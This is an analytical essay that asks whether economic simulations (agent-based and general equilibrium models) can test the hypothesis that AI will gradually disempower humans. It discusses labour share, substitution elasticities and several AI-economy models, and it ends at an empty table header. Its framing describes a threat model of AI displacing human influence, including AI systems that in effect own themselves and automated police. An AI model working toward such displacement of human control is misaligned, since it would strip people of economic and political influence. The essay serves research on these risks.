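# What agent-based economic simulations can and cannot tell us about gradual human disempowerment

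## What is gradual disempowerment, and which economic models bear on it?

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people will lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step, and perhaps permanently, as artificial intelligence (AI) takes over the work they now do in each. The term comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which contrasts the idea with the more familiar scenario of AI systems suddenly seizing control. By October 2026, the idea had reached a general audience through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

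Economists mostly use two kinds of large model to simulate how automation affects wages, profits and public budgets. In an agent-based model (ABM), many households, firms or voters follow rules and interact period by period, and their actions add up to economy-wide totals. In a computable general equilibrium (CGE) model, the modeller fits a whole economy to real accounts and solves for the prices at which supply equals demand in every market. Whether either kind can test a hypothesis about human influence depends on which part of the hypothesis is being tested.

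### The argument and its six links

Kulveit and colleagues observe that large institutions serve people reasonably well, and attribute this partly to the deliberate control people exert by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. They think the larger reason is that institutions depend on people. Firms need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and songs and ideologies need people to repeat them. Rulers and managers who neglect the people they need get worse results, so they have a reason to keep those people fed and educated even where nobody votes.

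In their everyday example, a person in a rich city can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas earn a living by supplying it, and she can pay because somebody wants her work. In the United States, human wants drive most of the demand, with consumer spending making up about 70 percent of GDP. Human effort also drives most of the supply, and the labour share, the fraction of national income that people receive for work, has stayed near 60 percent for over a century.

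A similar argument applies to states. Governments that needed an educated workforce and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights, and even a dictatorship needs people for its police, who can refuse an order. A cruder check applied to culture, since an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI can do the work, generate the tax revenue, police the population and spread the ideas, the need for people shrinks in all these areas at once.

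Kulveit and colleagues remark that the role the need for human labour plays is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen a society without it. This also makes their claim hard to test, since there are only partial historical cases to study.

They present their case as six claims about societal systems in general. For a comparison with economic models it is more useful to cut the case into six causal links, each of which a modeller can put in or leave out:

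1. AI takes over work and the labour share falls. Firms adopt AI because their rivals do, and they can copy a trained system for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. People also stop acquiring skills that they expect machines to have, which speeds up the replacement.
2. Ownership of the new capital concentrates or moves abroad. Wages reach most households, whereas profits go to owners, who may be few or may live in another country. Kulveit and colleagues add a stranger possibility, that some AI systems come to own themselves in effect.
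3. Spending, and so production, follows human wants less. As households receive a smaller part of all income, firms earn more by supplying whoever has the money, for instance by building computing infrastructure for other AI operations.
4. Economic power becomes political influence while the state depends less on its citizens. Companies that profit from automation lobby for rules that favour it. A treasury that lives on AI profits can manage without the goodwill of wage earners, and automated police and armies remove the officer who might refuse.
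5. Culture and everyday decisions pass to AI. AI systems write more of what people read and advise them on more of what they do. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot use, ties this to the economy: teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone even when the teams' output misrepresents what people value.
6. The losses reinforce each other and nobody can reverse them. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. That restores household spending, but the citizens now depend on a state that no longer depends on them.

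The links are in this order partly for convenience. A society could hand its decisions to AI advisers while everyone still had a job, so the fifth link can hold without the first. Some links are also easier to measure than others. Statistical offices already measure incomes, ownership and spending in money, but political and cultural influence has no accepted unit. The claim that the losses are irreversible is about how the whole system behaves over decades, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios reach irreversible loss by assuming uninterrupted technological progress.

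### Being poor and being without influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth or grow richer but lose influence over economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is rich, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

Rising wages could hide a fall in workers' share of income. If the labour share fell from 60 percent to 6 while output grew twentyfold, total wages would double. Growth theory leaves open whether anything like this would happen. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of growth models, finds that full automation of production robustly lowers the labour share, while wages may rise or fall. In a model by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), the labour share converges to zero, but wages converge to the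 cost of the computing power that could reproduce a person's work.

Income and political influence can also diverge. The standard example is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar revenue and needs little from its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use it to show that rulers become more independent of the population when they do not have to tax it. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, instead claims that countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman leave most of their citizens in abject poverty. That is a poor description of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where most citizens live comfortably by world standards but have little say over who governs them. If oil states are evidence for the hypothesis at all, they are evidence about influence more than about poverty. A model that reports only incomes would show Saudi citizens doing rather well and miss their lack of influence.

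It is also hard to say how much influence people would have to lose to count as disempowered. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a score for human agency that runs from 0, where people have no meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, to 1, where they have a great deal. A low score is not enough for permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people have lost every realistic means of regaining their influence. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules or dismiss the delegate. As the paper notes, the score does not specify how influence is spread among people, and choosing which kinds of influence to count is partly a value judgment. Economics has no equivalent measure, so a modeller studying disempowerment has to use a proxy, usually the labour share or the distribution of wealth.

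### One bean market, treated twice

Tesfatsion (2005), in *Agent-Based Computational Modeling and Macroeconomics*, describes two versions of a toy economy that illustrate the difference between the two kinds of model. Some firms make hash, others make beans, and consumers eat both. Every consumer owns an equal share of every firm.

In the first version, an imaginary auctioneer finds the prices at which supply meets demand. Everyone expects those prices correctly, and buyers find sellers at no cost. In the bean market alone, for example, consumers might want 120 − 20*p* bags at a price of *p* dollars, while firms offer 10*p*. The two quantities are equal only at $4, where consumers buy 40 bags. The modeller solves for that price without modelling how the firms arrived at it.

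In the second version, Tesfatsion removes the auctioneer and has to specify other procedures for everything it did. Each firm now posts a price and quantity based on the profits from its earlier choices. Consumers go to the cheapest seller first, firms that run short ration what they have, and the leftover buyers and sellers try again. Suppose the bean firms all post $5 and together bring 50 bags. Consumers want only 20 at that price, and because beans keep for one period, 30 bags go to waste. Firms close if their debts exceed their assets, and consumers die if they cannot buy enough to live on. The surviving firms adjust their offers, and the next period begins. The price may settle near $4 or keep fluctuating, or the whole economy may collapse. The modeller runs the simulation many times to find out which happens.

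A CGE model scales the first version up to a real economy. The Open University's *What is a Computable General Equilibrium Model?* starts with single markets and links them through flows of money. Producers pay wages and rents, households spend that income on goods, and the spending becomes the producers' revenue. A shock in one industry then spreads to all the others through incomes and prices. The strength of this approach is that all the money spent in the model has to come from somewhere. An ABM scales up the second version. It can show bankruptcies, unsold goods and people who fall out of the market, none of which can occur when an auctioneer has already balanced supply and demand in every market.

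That freedom requires the modeller to make many choices. Tesfatsion warns that under strong positive feedback, where a change sets off effects that enlarge it, small differences in starting conditions can lead to radically different outcomes. The sixth link of the disempowerment argument is the claim that such feedback exists, so a modeller who includes it should expect results to vary widely with details nobody can measure.

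### Calibration, validation and closure

Calibration means setting a model's parameters so that it matches chosen data. UNCTAD's *General equilibrium*, a chapter in a guide to trade policy analysis, describes how this is done for computable general equilibrium (CGE) models. The modeller collects a country's accounts for a single year or an average of years, and adjusts them until they are consistent. The modeller then takes elasticities, which measure how strongly buyers and producers respond to prices, from other sources, and sets the remaining parameters so that the model reproduces these accounts. To study a change in policy or technology, the modeller then computes a new equilibrium and compares it with the original.

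The bean market shows that a model can fit the data exactly and still give the wrong prediction. Suppose the accounts record 40 bags sold at $4. The demand curve 120 − 20*p* fits them exactly, and so does 80 − 10*p*, which describes buyers who respond less to price. Now a machine lets firms offer 30 more bags at any price. With the first curve, the price falls to $3, sales rise to 60 bags, and the firms' revenue rises from $160 to $180. With the second, the price falls to $2.50, sales rise to 55 bags, and revenue falls to $137.50. Whether the machine raises or lowers the industry's revenue therefore depends on how strongly buyers respond to price, which has to be learned from something other than these accounts.

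Validation is a harder test, which compares the model with data or events that the modeller did not use to set its parameters. CGE modellers often skip it, and UNCTAD summarises the main criticism of the method as "the model is never confronted with the data." ABMs are difficult to validate for a different reason. Repeated runs often produce several clusters of outcomes, but there is only one real history to compare them with, and Tesfatsion points out that this history might be an unlikely outcome of even an entirely correct model.

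Closure is the modeller's choice of what adjusts to balance the accounts. For example, savings must equal investment, but economic theory does not determine which of them adjusts. The Open University's *Macro Closure* describes two common choices. In a savings-driven model, households save a fixed percentage of their income, and investment adjusts to match those savings. In an investment-driven model, the amount of investment is fixed, and the households' saving rate adjusts until savings match it.

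*Sensitivity of Computable General Equilibrium Models to Macroeconomic Closure Rules* found that the solutions of one standard model of Nigeria and Tanzania changed with the closure rule. It simulated a halving of import taxes and a 10 percent rise in farm productivity, each under about ten closure rules.

For automation, the labour-market closure probably matters most. If machines take over bean packing, a model with flexible wages will show every packer employed somewhere, possibly for less money, while a model with fixed wages will show some of them out of work. According to UNCTAD, the dominant tradition in CGE modelling generally assumes full employment. Under that assumption, nobody in the model would be unemployed even if AI could do every job, so the absence of unemployment in its results would not be evidence about the real world.

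### What the existing models were built for

Economists built few of their models to study disempowerment. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) is typical of current work. It uses a general equilibrium model, calibrated to the 2023 accounts of the 27 European Union member states both together and individually, to study whether automation will widen or narrow government deficits. In the baseline, where firms can obtain as much capital as they want at the going return, output and wages rise while the labour share falls, so workers lose in relative terms but not in absolute wages. The model does not cover whether governments would then pay less attention to wage earners. The phrase "economic power" can also mislead, because in *The Global Transition*, a simulation of ageing and automation in 17 world regions, it refers to the standing of regions relative to one another.

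Standard CGE conventions also exclude some of the six links from the start. UNCTAD describes households as the ultimate owners of all land, labour and capital, and firms hand over all their profits to them. All income therefore ends up with humans, so production cannot drift away from human wants, however much of the work machines do. The government is often passive, collecting taxes and paying them out under rules that the analyst has written and that no owner of capital can bend. Kulveit's later essay *Post AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* makes a similar criticism of economists who model artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically any intellectual work. He wants them to state whether the AIs in their models own capital or consume anything, and what system of government they assume. He also wishes that more than "5-10 economists" were working seriously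 on such questions.

There are exceptions. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines human economic power as the human part of all labour income, counting what AGI "earns" as labour income too:

$$P = \frac{H}{H + A}$$

Here *P* is human economic power, *H* is the human wage multiplied by the amount of human labour, and *A* is the same product for AGI. The paper assumes that the human wage falls exponentially as AGI labour grows, while the AGI wage rises. Human power declines in the model because of these wage equations, so the result illustrates the hypothesis but doesn't test it. The definition of economic power is also narrow, since it ignores votes and gives a retired billionaire no power.

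*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) comes closer to modelling influence itself. It considers one person who takes advice from an AI, and measures disempowerment as the gap between how well she could have achieved her original goals alone and how well she can expect to achieve them once the advice has shaped her behaviour. The model leaves out cases where the AI changes her goals. It also has no firms, wages or government, so it doesn't show how millions of such gaps would add up.

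Most of the evidence therefore comes from models of automation, and it bears on some of the six links more than others. If such models showed the labour share holding up under very capable AI, much of the economic argument would lose its basis, since households would still earn wages and governments would still depend on taxing them. A falling labour share would be less conclusive, because it would leave open who owns the machines, what governments do with the revenue, and whether citizens who earn less of the national income also have less political influence.

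## When does automation lower the labour share, and do wages fall with it?

The disempowerment argument starts with AI taking over work and the labour share falling. In economic models, the labour share can fall because firms buy more machines of the kinds they already use, or because new machines can do tasks that only people could do before. The second change is much more likely to lower wages.

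### Adding machines

Most models of automation use some version of the constant-elasticity production function, which gives output *Y* from capital *K* and labour *L*:

$$Y = A\left[aK^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-a)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here *A* is the general level of productivity and *a*, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of capital in production. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can replace one input with the other. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of machines, firms raise the number of machines per worker by about σ percent. A σ near zero means that machines and people work in nearly fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers. An infinite σ means that one machine can always replace the same number of people.

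In a competitive market, firms pay for each input what its last unit adds to output. Taking the derivatives of *Y* for capital and labour, multiplying each by the quantity used, and dividing one by the other gives the ratio of capital income to labour income:

$$\frac{\text{capital income}}{\text{labour income}} = \frac{a}{1-a}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

Suppose the labour share is 60 percent when *K*/*L* is 1, so that *a* is 0.4. Now the number of machines grows tenfold while the number of workers stays the same. The table shows the new labour share, with output and the wage as multiples of their starting levels.

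| σ | Labour share | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 87% | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 60% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 41% | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 24% | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Infinite | 13% | 4.6 | 1.0 |

The results differ because σ determines how far each machine's earnings fall, relative to a worker's, as machines become more plentiful. At σ = 1, they fall tenfold, which exactly cancels the tenfold increase in machines and leaves the owners' share unchanged. At σ = 0.6, they fall about 46-fold, so the owners' share shrinks. At σ = 3, they roughly halve, so the owners' share grows.

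Wages rise in every row except the last, because a worker with more equipment produces more. At σ = 1.5 the wage more than doubles, even though the labour share drops by almost a third. In the last row, where equipment and workers are perfect substitutes, the wage stays the same rather than falling.

Most estimates of σ for capital as a whole are below 1. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that low substitutability is a robust result for the United States. Luduvice and Pinheiro's *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (2026) treats AI hardware as a separate kind of capital and also estimates an elasticity below 1, about 0.89, between it and a bundle of skilled workers and their equipment. But their data cover AI's early years. By their measure, the American stock of AI capital grew from $15 billion in 2018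 to $625 billion in 2024, but its weight in production was still only about 2.4 percent.

If σ is below 1 and stays there, adding machines will raise the labour share. The first step of the disempowerment argument then depends on the other mechanism.

### Moving tasks from people to machines

In the formula, *a* rises when machines take over human tasks. If *a* rises from 0.4 to 0.7 at the start of the example, where *K*/*L* is 1, the labour share falls from 60 to 30 percent. Output does not change, because the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of *a*, so the wage halves. These results hold for any value of σ.

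Firms would hardly automate without some gain in productivity, but *A* would have to double to restore the old wage. Abundant machines also help offset the fall in the wage. With σ = 1 and ten machines per worker, the same change in *a* doubles output and leaves the wage almost unchanged, while with a hundred, the wage doubles.

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) model the tasks in production explicitly, placing them on a line from *N* − 1 to *N*, with the tasks people do best relative to machines at the top. Machines do the tasks up to a point *I*, and people do the rest. In this model, σ measures how easily one task can replace another, and when σ equals 1, the labour share is *N* − *I*.

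With *N* at 1 and *I* at 0.4, people do 60 percent of the tasks and earn 60 percent of the income. Automation that raises *I* to 0.7 cuts both to 30 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the displacement effect and show that it lowers an industry's labour share whatever the value of σ.

Automation also has a productivity effect, which raises demand for labour. It makes the product cheaper, output expands, and firms need more people for the tasks that machines still can't do. Whether wages fall depends on whether this effect is larger than the loss of work to machines. Wages are most likely to fall when the replaced workers were low-paid and the machine is only slightly better than they were. A supermarket that installs self-service tills, for instance, may save very little per sale, so prices barely fall and few new customers arrive, but the cashiers have lost their tasks.

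New tasks can reverse the displacement. If *N* rises from 1 to 1.3 while *I* stays at 0.7, people again do a stretch of tasks 0.6 long and the labour share returns to 60 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect, and think it explains why the labour share stayed fairly stable through earlier waves of automation. In American industry data, they find that displacement was stronger and reinstatement weaker in the three decades before their study than in the decades before that. But they infer both effects from changes in industry labour shares that ordinary substitution can't explain, so a rise in employers' market power could look like automation in their results.

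The main uncertainty for AI is about *N*. The model defines new tasks as ones at which people have an advantage. If AI systems can do the new tasks as well as the old ones, inventing more tasks no longer raises the labour share.

### Two thresholds

Wabenga Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, puts the two opposing effects into a single equation. In his model, firms combine ordinary physical capital with a bundle of labour and AI capital. The elasticity σ now describes substitution between labour and AI inside the bundle. If AI capital grows by 1 percent, with physical capital and hours of work held constant, the wage changes by

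$$(1-\alpha)s - \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}\,s$$

percent, where α is the share of income that goes to physical capital and *s* is AI's share of the bundle's income. The first term is the productivity effect, equal to the rise in output per worker. The second is the displacement effect, equal to the fall in the labour share.

The labour share therefore falls if σ is above 1, but the wage falls only if σ is above 1/α, which is about 3 when α is 0.33. Between these two thresholds, AI raises the wage and lowers the labour share. Wabenga Yango sets σ at 2 and *s* at about 0.21. With these values, a 10 percent increase in AI capital raises output by 1.4 percent and the wage by 0.35 percent, and lowers the labour share by about 1 percent of its level.

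The wage can fall in this model because physical capital stays fixed, although extra machines never lowered it in the table. AI systems that closely resemble workers have to share the existing factories and offices with them. If the factories and offices grew in step with the bundle, the wage would not fall even with perfect substitutes. The upper threshold is therefore best read as a short-run result.

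Wabenga Yango assumes the value of 2 rather than estimating it. He notes that direct estimates for labour and AI are scarce, and cites estimates for capital in general that run from 0.4 to about 1.3. He describes 2 as conservative, which is fair for the wage, since lower values make a rise in pay more likely. The description is less fair for the labour share, because most of the estimates he cites are below 1, where his model predicts that AI would raise the labour share.

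### Did a falling share raise American wages?

*Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) argues that wages have already risen while the labour share fell. The wage equals the labour share multiplied by output per hour. Automation reduces the labour share but may increase output per hour, so the wage may be highest at some labour share between 0 and 1. The paper proves that in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, this wage-maximising share depends only on capital per hour worked.

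Autor and Kausik then fit the constant-elasticity formula to American data for 1954–2019 and to shorter series, starting in 1995, for Japan and ten European countries. They estimate that the labour share is above the wage-maximising level in all twelve countries. For the United States, a 1 percent fall in the labour share goes with a 2.4 percent rise in the wage. By this estimate, the declining share accounts for about 16 percent of the growth in American real wages over the period. In the other eleven countries the labour share rose slightly on average, which they estimate held wage growth back by about 6 percent.

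These estimates are more fragile than the theorem. Consider the simple case of σ = 1, which is close to their American estimate of 0.92. A 1 percent fall in the labour share then changes the wage by

$$\lambda \ln\left(\frac{K}{L}\right) - 1$$

percent, where λ is the labour share. Suppose λ is 0.6 and there is $250 of capital for each hour worked. The wage rises by 2.3 percent. Now count the same capital in thousands of dollars, so that *K*/*L* is 0.25. The wage falls by 1.8 percent.

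The 16 percent figure illustrates what Autor and Kausik's formula implies, and is rather weak evidence that automation raised wages by that amount. The calculation holds *A* constant while machines take over tasks, which amounts to an assumption about how productive the machines are at those tasks. Autor and Kausik build this assumption into their regression instead of estimating it. Changing the units changes the assumption but nothing about the economy, so the figure shouldn't be treated as a measured fact.

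They also point out that the result requires competition. If the labour share falls because firms gain market power, wages fall directly, with no extra output to make up for it. The historical evidence is more secure. The American labour share fell by about 0.1 percent a year from 1954 to 2019 while real wages grew, so a falling labour share and rising wages can at least coexist for decades.

### What would push the labour share to zero?

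If the labour share fell from 60 to 40 percent, wages would still be a major source of household income and tax revenue. The disempowerment argument is much stronger if the share approaches zero, which Trammell and Patel expect once AI and robots can do all work. Albrecht (2026) replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that a zero share is a "knife-edge" case that requires one of two extreme conditions.

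One is that capital and labour are perfect substitutes throughout the economy, so that people have no comparative advantage in anything. The other is that σ is above 1 and capital grows without limit relative to labour. For capital to keep growing, the return on each new machine must exceed the rate at which machines lose value plus the return savers demand. Albrecht thinks fast progress makes this harder, because next year's chips make this year's obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want 3 percent, new machines must earn more than 33 percent a year, however many already exist. If the return falls below that, investment stops, perhaps with capital receiving 70 or 80 percent of income.

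The formula shows how demanding this is. When σ is above 1, the return on capital falls as machines accumulate, but never below

$$A\,a^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

With *A* at 1, *a* at 0.4 and output measured annually, the floor is about 25 percent a year at σ = 3 and 6 percent at σ = 1.5. Both floors are below Albrecht's hurdle, so the labour share stays above zero in both economies. If automation also raises *a* to 0.7, the floors rise to 59 and 34 percent, and both exceed the hurdle. The exact percentages depend on the arbitrary value of *A*, but a range of values leads to a zero labour share, so "knife-edge" is too strong for the second condition. The condition is still demanding, and a shortage of land or energy could stop it from holding.

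The main reply to Albrecht is that AI might eventually do every essential task more cheaply than people can, in which case past estimates of σ would be a poor guide. For example, lorries and drivers are strong complements as long as every lorry needs a driver, so estimates of σ from that period will be low. Once machines can drive, the fleet can grow without more human drivers.

Restrepo makes this reply precise. He separates bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck and making pottery probably isn't. He assumes that computers can do any kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. The economy then automates all the bottlenecks, even if the different kinds of work are complements. From that point, people and computers add to output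 separately, so a worker's contribution stays fixed while total output keeps growing.

The labour share can fall even if people remain cheaper than AI at some supplementary work. Comparative advantage does not prevent this. If people specialised in one bottleneck, their fixed numbers would limit the whole economy, and it would become profitable to use computers for that work too.

The figures Restrepo cites suggest how far away the limit is. He puts a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and all the world's computers at about 10^21. At the lower figure, eight billion brains perform about 8 × 10^25, so computing power would have to grow roughly 80,000-fold to match them. The physical ceiling he quotes, 10^54, is high enough for the human share to become negligible.

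The disagreement comes down to two assumptions. In a later essay, *You are not a horse*, Albrecht accepts that a perfect substitute with any cost advantage would take over completely, but objects that the assumption of perfect substitution "is doing all the work". Restrepo also assumes that computing power grows without limit and doesn't ask whether anyone would find it worth paying for, so Albrecht's point about investment still stands.

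Some people would also pay for human work because a human does it. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows how powerful such a taste could be, using a consumer whose satisfaction is

$$u = 10\left(1-e^{-K}\right) + \left(1-e^{-L}\right)$$

where *K* is now the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* is the quantity of human services such as live concerts. Machine-made goods can give her ten times as much satisfaction in total. If *L* stays at 1 and prices follow the value of the last unit, labour receives about 9 percent of her spending when *K* is 1. It receives 52 percent when *K* is 5, and 99 percent when *K* is 10. She has so many machine-made goods by then that one more is worth almost nothing to her.

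The essay nonetheless concludes that such tastes will probably slow the labour share's decline without stopping it. The example assumes a fixed list of goods, but companies keep inventing new ones. The original Coca-Cola's share of American soda sales fell from more than half in 1940 to less than a fifth today because other firms developed alternatives. Human services also take time to enjoy, so a concert has to compete with whatever entertainment AI can produce. These are arguments by analogy, and Forethought concedes that people may go on preferring human athletes and chess players at any price.

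### Why the share is a poor measure of influence

The labour share can also stay constant while many workers' pay falls. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) models an economy in which workers build the AI. Workers who compete with the AI, such as translators and routine coders, earn less in absolute terms as it improves. The pay of nurses and managers keeps pace with GDP, and the pay of the engineers who build the AI grows faster than GDP. The competitive version of the model has no capital or profits, so all income is labour income and the labour share stays at 100 percent even as translators' pay falls.

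Market power can make the outcome worse for workers as a whole. *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (Barkan, 2024) models an economy in which one firm is the only employer and the only seller, and workers own no shares. Once automation becomes productive enough, the firm replaces its entire workforce. Its profit rises because it no longer pays wages, but total output falls. If the technology keeps improving, output eventually passes its old level, but the workers still earn nothing. An economy with only one firm is as unrealistic as one with perfect competition, but the contrast shows how much the favourable wage results above depend on competition.

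Where pay rises, a falling labour share is ambiguous evidence for the disempowerment hypothesis. In the table's economy with σ = 3, workers' pay rises by 57 percent, while income from capital grows more than sevenfold. Workers can afford more education, travel and political donations. But the owners of capital can outbid them far more easily, and the share of national income that a government can tax as wages falls from 60 percent to 24 percent. Whether workers have lost influence depends partly on whether influence comes from absolute or relative resources.

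## What do general equilibrium models of AI find?

A single production formula can show the labour share falling, but it leaves out occupations, foreign trade and the saving needed to pay for machines. CGE models include all three. *Occupations, Tasks and Generative AI* (Lennox and Dixon, 2026) uses a CGE model of Australia, with 45 industries and 97 occupations, to compare the economy with and without generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text and code).

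### Building the model

These models are built from accounts that record what each industry buys from every other industry, what it pays to workers and to the owners of capital, and who buys its output. Labour surveys add the number of people from each occupation who work in each industry. Lennox and Dixon start from 2019 figures and use a second model to project them to 2050, assuming no generative AI, so their baseline is a forecast.

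Modellers nest the production functions inside one another. At the outer level, an industry combines the goods it buys with its own work in fixed proportions, so a bakery that makes 10 percent more bread needs 10 percent more flour. The industry's own work combines buildings and vehicles with tasks at one inner level, and combines the tasks of different occupations at another. The elasticity of substitution is 0.5 at both inner levels.

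AI enters in the innermost box. A worker can do a task alone, a worker can do it with AI, or equipment running AI can do it without a worker. The firm picks the cheapest method for each task. Suppose a piece of legal research costs $100 in wages. Adding AI raises the cost to $110, but the worker gets through 1.5 times as much, so the research costs about $73. Equipment running AI costs $80 but does only 0.9 times as much, so the research costs about $89. The firm therefore gives its worker the AI. If wages later rise by 30 percent, the research costs about $93 with a worker using AI, and the firm automates it instead. AI raises wages in the model, so it encourages further automation.

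On the demand side, a single representative household receives all the income, saves part of it and spends the rest, buying more of whatever has become relatively cheap. The number of workers is fixed and everyone has a job. Higher wages attract people into an occupation, though some occupations require particular qualifications.

Each product's price and each occupation's wage adjust until supply equals demand, as in the auctioneer's bean market. But Lennox and Dixon fix the return on capital in advance. Firms obtain as much capital as they want at that return, and the household's saving rate adjusts to fund it. This is a version of the investment-driven closure.

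In their model, Lennox and Dixon make the two AI methods available and raise foreign demand for Australian exports by 10 percent, since other countries will be adopting AI too. They don't report results for the transition to the new equilibrium, which they assume takes roughly two decades.

### A larger economy with a smaller labour share

GDP is 29.8 percent higher in the economy with AI. AI making tasks more productive directly accounts for 10.1 percentage points of that gain, and the additional capital that firms install accounts for the other 19.7.

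Consumption, the better guide to how much people gain, rises by only 16.2 percent because the additional machines wear out and have to be replaced. Investment rises permanently from 34.5 to 40.7 percent of GDP, and the household saves more to finance it.

Of the tasks that people originally did, workers now do 46.7 percent with AI and 44.2 percent without it, while machines do 9.1 percent. The labour share nonetheless falls from 60.0 to 52.4 percent. By a rough calculation, moving 9.1 percent of labour's tasks to machines would cut a 60 percent labour share by about 5.5 points, most of the fall. The growth of capital-intensive industries such as mining probably explains some of the rest. The labour share can therefore drop by several points even if workers use AI far more often than it replaces them.

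Workers as a group still become richer. The figures imply that total pay rises by about an eighth, while income from capital rises by about half. Real wages rise in nearly every occupation, with keyboard operators a slight exception. Employment falls by up to 22 percent in lower-skilled office occupations and rises by up to 13 percent in manual ones. Changes within occupations are much larger, because tasks equal to about two thirds of all current work switch from one method to another.

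### The same exposure scores, very different gains

Lennox and Dixon take AI's abilities from scores by Jobs and Skills Australia, a government agency that used language models to rate descriptions of tasks. The average score is 0.64 for helping a worker and 0.38 for replacing one. The scores indicate the share of tasks on which AI could be useful, but not how useful it would be. To fill that gap, the modellers assume a probability distribution. Leaving aside the option of full automation, the share of tasks on which AI multiplies a worker's productivity by more than *x* is

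$$1-e^{-(\kappa/x)^{\alpha}}$$

They set κ so that the share at *x* = 1 matches the score. A lower value of the other parameter, α, means a fatter tail, with more tasks having very large gains.

With the average score of 0.64, AI at least doubles productivity on 0.8 percent of tasks if α is 7, on 3 percent if α is 5, and on 12 percent if α is 3. All three distributions fit the score exactly, so the score can't be used to choose between them. But lowering α from 7 to 3 more than doubles the GDP gain. Lennox and Dixon use 5 as their central value and acknowledge that there is little evidence to guide the choice. Across all their variations, the GDP gain ranges from 18.3 to 45.9 percent. Raising the main elasticities of substitution from 0.25 to 0.75 changes the gain by only 2.6 percentage points.

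The scores also limit how far automation can go in the model. Lennox and Dixon treat ratings published in 2025 as the technology's long-run potential, although AI systems have improved considerably since. If the ratings are too low, the model probably understates the fall in the labour share. The model also leaves out new tasks for people, which could make it overstate the fall.

### Trade models, where automation is an input

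Models built to study trade include less detail about why firms automate. *Through the looking glass* (Bekkers, Humphreys and colleagues, 2025) presents a World Trade Organization (WTO) model in which tasks move from labour to AI services and AI makes trading cheaper. Its four scenarios differ in the extent to which less-prepared economies catch up. In the most optimistic one, AI adds 13 percent to global GDP and 35 percent to trade over 15 years.

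The size of the productivity gain is an input to the model. The WTO's *Making trade and AI work together to the benefit of all* (2026) starts from existing projections for the United States and varies them by occupation. Lennox and Dixon point out that the WTO model also imposes the share of work that AI automates. In the legal research example, a 30 percent rise in wages would therefore not affect whether the firm automated. The amount of work people lose to AI is an input too, and the model calculates only the consequences.

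*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses a different shortcut. It first estimates how much AI will raise productivity in each industry of each country by combining the gains that studies have measured on particular tasks with each industry's exposure to AI and the likely pace of adoption. It then uses these estimates in a model of world trade. AI makes industries in the model more productive, but firms don't choose between people and machines, and the employed share of the population stays constant.

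In the central scenario, real income per person grows 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points faster per year, depending on the country. A country that is slow to adopt AI still benefits from cheaper imports, but its exporters become less competitive against foreign firms that use AI more. These results show how the gains might be divided among countries but offer little evidence on how workers and owners within a country would divide them.

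### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a far less detailed model but includes unemployment. The model represents the American economy with one final product, one kind of capital and two groups of workers, and it runs month by month to 2030. The Anthropic Institute published the paper. Anthropic develops the Claude AI models, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

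The modellers choose how much work AI can affect, how widely people use it, how much cheaper it makes the work, how often it replaces the worker, and how many new tasks appear. They then choose how hard it is to change occupation. To a first approximation, the logarithm of the labour share changes by

$$-(1-\rho)\psi q+(1-\sigma)\psi q a-(1-\sigma)\frac{s_K}{s_L}\Delta\ln r$$

Here *q* is the share of work that involves AI, ψ is the part of *q* that AI does alone, and ρ is the number of new human tasks per automated task. The logarithmic cost saving is *a*, the rental price of capital is *r*, and the initial shares of capital and labour are *s<sub>K</sub>* and *s<sub>L</sub>*. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.5.

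In the middle scenario, *q* is 0.12, ψ is 0.75, ρ is 0.25, *a* is 0.45 and the rental price of capital rises by 4.6 percent. Losing tasks to machines lowers the labour share by about 6.8 percent of its level. The tasks that people keep become relatively expensive and account for more spending, which adds back 2.0 percent. The higher rental price of capital then subtracts 1.5 percent. Together, these changes lower the labour share from 60 to about 56.4 percent, close to the 56.1 percent in the full simulation.

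The first three rows of the table are assumptions, and the rest are results for the start of 2030. Changes in GDP, income and wages are relative to the same economy without AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
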